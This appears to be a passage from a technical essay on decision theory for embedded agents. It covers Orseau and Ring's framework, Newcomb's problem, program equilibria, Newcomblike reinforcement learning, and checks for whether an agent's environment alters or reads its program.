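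For example, suppose the belt's designer gives equal weight to each of the next three days, and u is the share of items sorted correctly that day. On 2M, the careful reader has a 50% chance each morning of burning out the processor, after which it sorts nothing. Working backwards, its value is 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6 with one day left, 0.5 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 1/4 with two days left, and 0.5 × (1/3 + 1/4) = 7/24, or about 0.29, at the start. Guess left never damages the processor, and its value is 0.6. Under Definition 6, 2M cannot be damaged, so the ranking is reversed, with the careful reader at 1 and guess left at 0.6. When damage is counted, the careful reader is better only if the daily chance of burning out is below about 23%.

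The limit l̃ applies only to the initial agent. After the first step, the agent can grow to whatever size the environment permits. Orseau and Ring need the limit because nothing is known about the environment at the start, and the best initial agent might otherwise be infinitely long. With the limit, there are finitely many initial agents, so a best one exists, as in Definition 6. Orseau and Ring interpret l̃ as the number of bits that programmers are ready to use. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the limit wouldn't be necessary in a finite environment.

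The two definitions compare like this:

| | Definition 6 | Orseau and Ring |
|---|---|---|
| The designer chooses | A program l that M can run | An initial agent of at most l̃ bits |
| What stays fixed | l and M | Nothing about the agent |
| What does the computing | M, with the same allowance at every step | The environment |
| Uncertainty about the world | p(E) | ρ |
| What the utility function scores | The history of environment states | The history of the agent's contents |

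The last row matters less than it may seem, because Orseau and Ring allow πₜ to cover the whole environment after the start. In one of their examples, the environment is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule. The initial agent is a square of cells, and u is 1 as long as some pattern in it, its "heart", survives. The agent may have to learn about its surroundings to protect the heart from gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. It may also drift away from the square where it began.

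Definition 6 is roughly the special case in which ρ draws an environment from p and then runs M on the same l forever. The match is inexact because Orseau and Ring's utility must be a weighted sum over time steps. A designer who needs the general case must supply ρ, which describes the entire world, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". They also concede that their framework may be a step backward for a narrow task, since it hides the loop of percepts and actions and makes the agent's actions harder to reason about.

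Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach still depends on a sort of super-intelligent designer who stands outside the world and selects an agent to put into it. The objection also applies to Definition 6. Orseau and Ring say that programmers are part of the environment too, but their formula still compares initial agents from outside. It doesn't require an agent to reason about itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how difficult such reasoning can be. In one model based on formal logic, an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment can put off an important task forever. Orseau and Ring's formula would give such an agent a low value, but it doesn't provide a way to build a better one.

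### Newcomb's problem

An environment that contains the agent's code can also respond to that code. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Such an environment can reward two agents differently even if they always act alike, whereas Leike and Hutter's hostile environments could do so only after the agents had acted differently.

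The best-known example of an environment that responds to more than the agent's actions is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. There are two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

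In the framework's notation, there are two environments, which differ only in their initial state. The agent gets the same percept in both, because it can't see into the opaque box. With utility measured in dollars, the programs "one box" and "both boxes" have these values:

| Program | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

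If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, and p doesn't depend on the program, then "one box" is worth $1,000,000p and "both boxes" is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. "Both boxes" is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so it is the best program by Definition 6.

Now suppose the predictor fills the boxes by inspecting the program. This is feasible, because every step of M is finite, so the predictor can run l on a copy of M and see what it does. The initial state X₀ now depends on l, and the value formula has to become

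V(l, M, 𝓔) = Σ p(E | l) V(l, M, E), summed over all E in 𝓔.

With a perfect predictor, the opaque box is full for "one box" and empty for "both boxes". The programs are then worth $1,000,000 and $1,000 respectively, so the ranking reverses. If the predictor is instead right with probability a, "one box" is worth 1,000,000a and "both boxes" is worth 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000, so "one box" is better whenever a is above 0.5005.

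Philosophers disagree about what someone standing in front of the boxes should do. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both, since the choice can no longer affect what is inside. The designer doesn't have to settle this, because the designer chooses the program before the predictor fills the boxes, and that choice causes the opaque box to be full or empty. So even someone who favors taking both boxes can agree that the designer should install a program that takes only the opaque one.

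*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) generalises such problems. It calls the parts of the environment that depend on the agent's policy "dependants", and uses a "dependence function" to give each dependant's policy as a function of the agent's. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is the only dependant.

### Programs that behave alike but earn different amounts

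A predictor that runs the program bases its prediction on the program's behaviour, so two programs with the same agent function get the same prediction and still have the same value. If the predictor only reads the program's text, the two programs can get different predictions and therefore have different values.

Suppose a program is a list of the instructions "one", "both" and "stop", and nothing after "stop" ever runs. A suspicious predictor searches the text and leaves the opaque box empty if it finds the word "both":

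| Program | What it does | Opaque box | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, stop | Takes the opaque box | Full | 1,000,000 |
| one, stop, both | Takes the opaque box | Empty | 0 |
| both, stop | Takes both boxes | Empty | 1,000 |

The first two programs in the table have the same agent function, but one earns $1,000,000 and the other nothing, so we can no longer work out a program's value from its agent function. Definition 5 fails because finding the best agent function requires each one to have a single value, and this one does not. Definition 6 still works if we replace p(E) with p(E | l), because L_M is still finite and each program still has a value.

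*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which every player can read the others' code. Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In one version, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. If the players choose actions directly, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

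In Tennenholtz's version, the players submit programs instead. Let P be the program "if the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both players submit P, both earn 3. A player who switches to any other text earns at most 1, because P then defects. Neither player can gain by switching, so Tennenholtz calls the two copies of P a program equilibrium. According to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), J. V. Howard had already published a program in 1988 that prints "Same Program" when given a copy of its own text.

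Tennenholtz extends the result to any number of players. Program equilibria can produce any combination of strategies in which each player earns at least as much as the others could hold that player down to, because the programs can be written to punish anyone who submits a different text.

In this game, programs with the same agent function can also earn different payoffs. Let Q contain a quotation of P's text and cooperate exactly when the other program's text matches the quotation. If we count the other program's text as the percept, P and Q take the same action on every percept. But against an opponent who has submitted P, P earns 3 and Q earns 0, because Q cooperates while the opponent's copy of P defects against any text different from its own.

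Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice, since two programmers would have to write identical text. His alternative program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until a simulated program cooperates outright. Each program in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects earns an average of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against it, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation.

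Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this type respond in the same way to any two opponents that behave identically. This restores the link between value and agent function, but the programs take longer to run. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average, so an agent that has to answer within a few steps may run out of time and output null.

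### Learning when the environment responds to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to an agent's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses its actions) but not to its code. The next state and the reward may depend on the policy as well as on the action the agent takes. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) similarly considers environments that simulate the agent and base their outputs on what it would do.

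Bell and colleagues study what happens when an ordinary learning agent faces such an environment. These agents estimate the reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability x, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. Taking one box then earns 10x on average, and taking both earns 10x + 5. Since taking both earns 5 more whatever x is, the agent learns to take both. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5x, so always taking both boxes earns 5, while always taking one earns 10.

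More generally, Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can only settle on a "ratifiable" policy, one that chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes this result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, rather than only learning the values of actions. Definition 6 already evaluates whole programs, so with p(E | l) it picks the policy that earns 10.

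Randomising can help here, as it helped the absent-minded driver. In the Death in Damascus problem, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city he predicts you will choose. If surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, a deterministic program is worth 0, because Death always finds you. A program that chooses each city with probability one half is worth 5 if Death can predict the probabilities but not the toss. As with the driver, tossing a coin beforehand to choose between the two deterministic programs gains nothing, because Death can read the one installed.

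### When the boundary can be derived

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, start with an agent embedded in its environment and prove that the usual separation holds under a certain condition. Their environments consist of cells that all follow the same local rule and together can simulate any algorithm. One example is the Game of Life, in which each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours.

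The agent occupies a finite set Θ of internal cells and has finite sets of input and output cells. One rule determines the next internal state from the present inputs and internal state, and another determines the outputs. To see what else could affect the agent, let bᵏ(Θ) be the outside cells whose present values, along with those of the internal cells, determine the internal state k steps later. In the Game of Life, influence travels one cell per step, so for a 10 × 10 block of internal cells, b¹(Θ) is the surrounding ring of 44 cells and b²(Θ) is a two-cell-wide ring of 96 cells.

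The condition is that, for some k, bᵏ(Θ) is exactly the set of input cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent then faces an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process. It receives inputs as percepts, keeps an internal state and produces outputs as actions. The boundary follows from the environment's rule and the choice of cells, so it doesn't have to be assumed. But the proof yields only a Mealy machine, so it doesn't separate the program from the architecture.

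The agent's capacity can't exceed its number of internal states. A block of 100 cells with two possible values each has 2^100 states, so it can't hold more than 100 bits. Lewandowski and colleagues write this limit as |Θ|, which has to mean the number of states, not the number of cells. Like any finite agent, then, an embedded agent can't produce some behaviours. It also can't be arbitrarily small, and one of its steps may take several steps of the environment, so it generally can't perceive the environment in full detail.

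The condition rules out any influence on the internal cells, within k steps, from cells that don't count as inputs. If the inputs are all on the left of the block, a glider arriving from the right violates it. A modeller can restore the condition by counting the whole ring as input, but then a glider that scrambles the agent's memory counts as a percept, like the interference on the belt. The description also doesn't suit an agent that moves, grows or copies itself, because Θ is a fixed set of cells. It would no longer fit Orseau and Ring's heart pattern once the pattern drifted out of its original square.

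However, the condition still allows the environment to read the program, because it restricts what can affect the internal cells but not what they can affect. In the Game of Life, the cells next to the block respond to its outermost cells whether or not the modeller has labelled those as outputs. In the proof, the environment's state is the whole grid, including the agent's own cells, so installing a different program changes the environment's initial state, and other parts of the grid can respond to the change. The result largely justifies a fixed M, but it doesn't justify a fixed p.

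### A test for modellers

To find out whether the separated description is safe, a modeller can run two checks, one for alteration and one for reading.

One can check for alteration by recording every percept the agent receives in use, feeding the same percepts to an identical controller in a protected room, and comparing the actions. If the machine makes random choices, those must be recorded and replayed too. The induction that showed f to be well defined also shows that the two controllers must act identically at every step, unless something has reached the machine by another route. If interference flips 5% of the rough reader's verdicts, the chance of seeing no difference in 100 items is about 0.6%.

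We can test whether the environment reads the program by taking two programs that act identically before some step t, installing each many times, and comparing the environment's states up to and including step t. Under Definition 2, X(t) depends only on the initial state and the actions before t, so the same states should occur equally often with both programs. Newcomb's problem fails this test at t = 0, before either program has acted, because the opaque box is full for one and empty for the other. The comparison should include some pairs of programs with the same agent function but different text, since these reveal a predictor who reads only the code.

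The description can still be safe to use after a failed check if the effect is too small to change which program is best. The rough reader outperforms guess left until interference flips more than 37.5% of its verdicts, whereas in Newcomb's problem a predictor barely better than chance is enough to reverse the ranking. If the effect is large enough to matter, the modeller can handle alteration by adding the disturbance to the percepts or using Orseau and Ring's formula, and handle reading by replacing p(E) with p(E | l).

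The check for reading can also miss a response that takes time to develop. Bell and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful style performs better. Once many cars drive carefully and people know that they rarely take risks, drivers may cut them off more often, lengthening journeys and removing some of the safety benefit. To detect this response, the modeller would have to change the program in every car in a city and wait until other drivers had learned how the cars behave.
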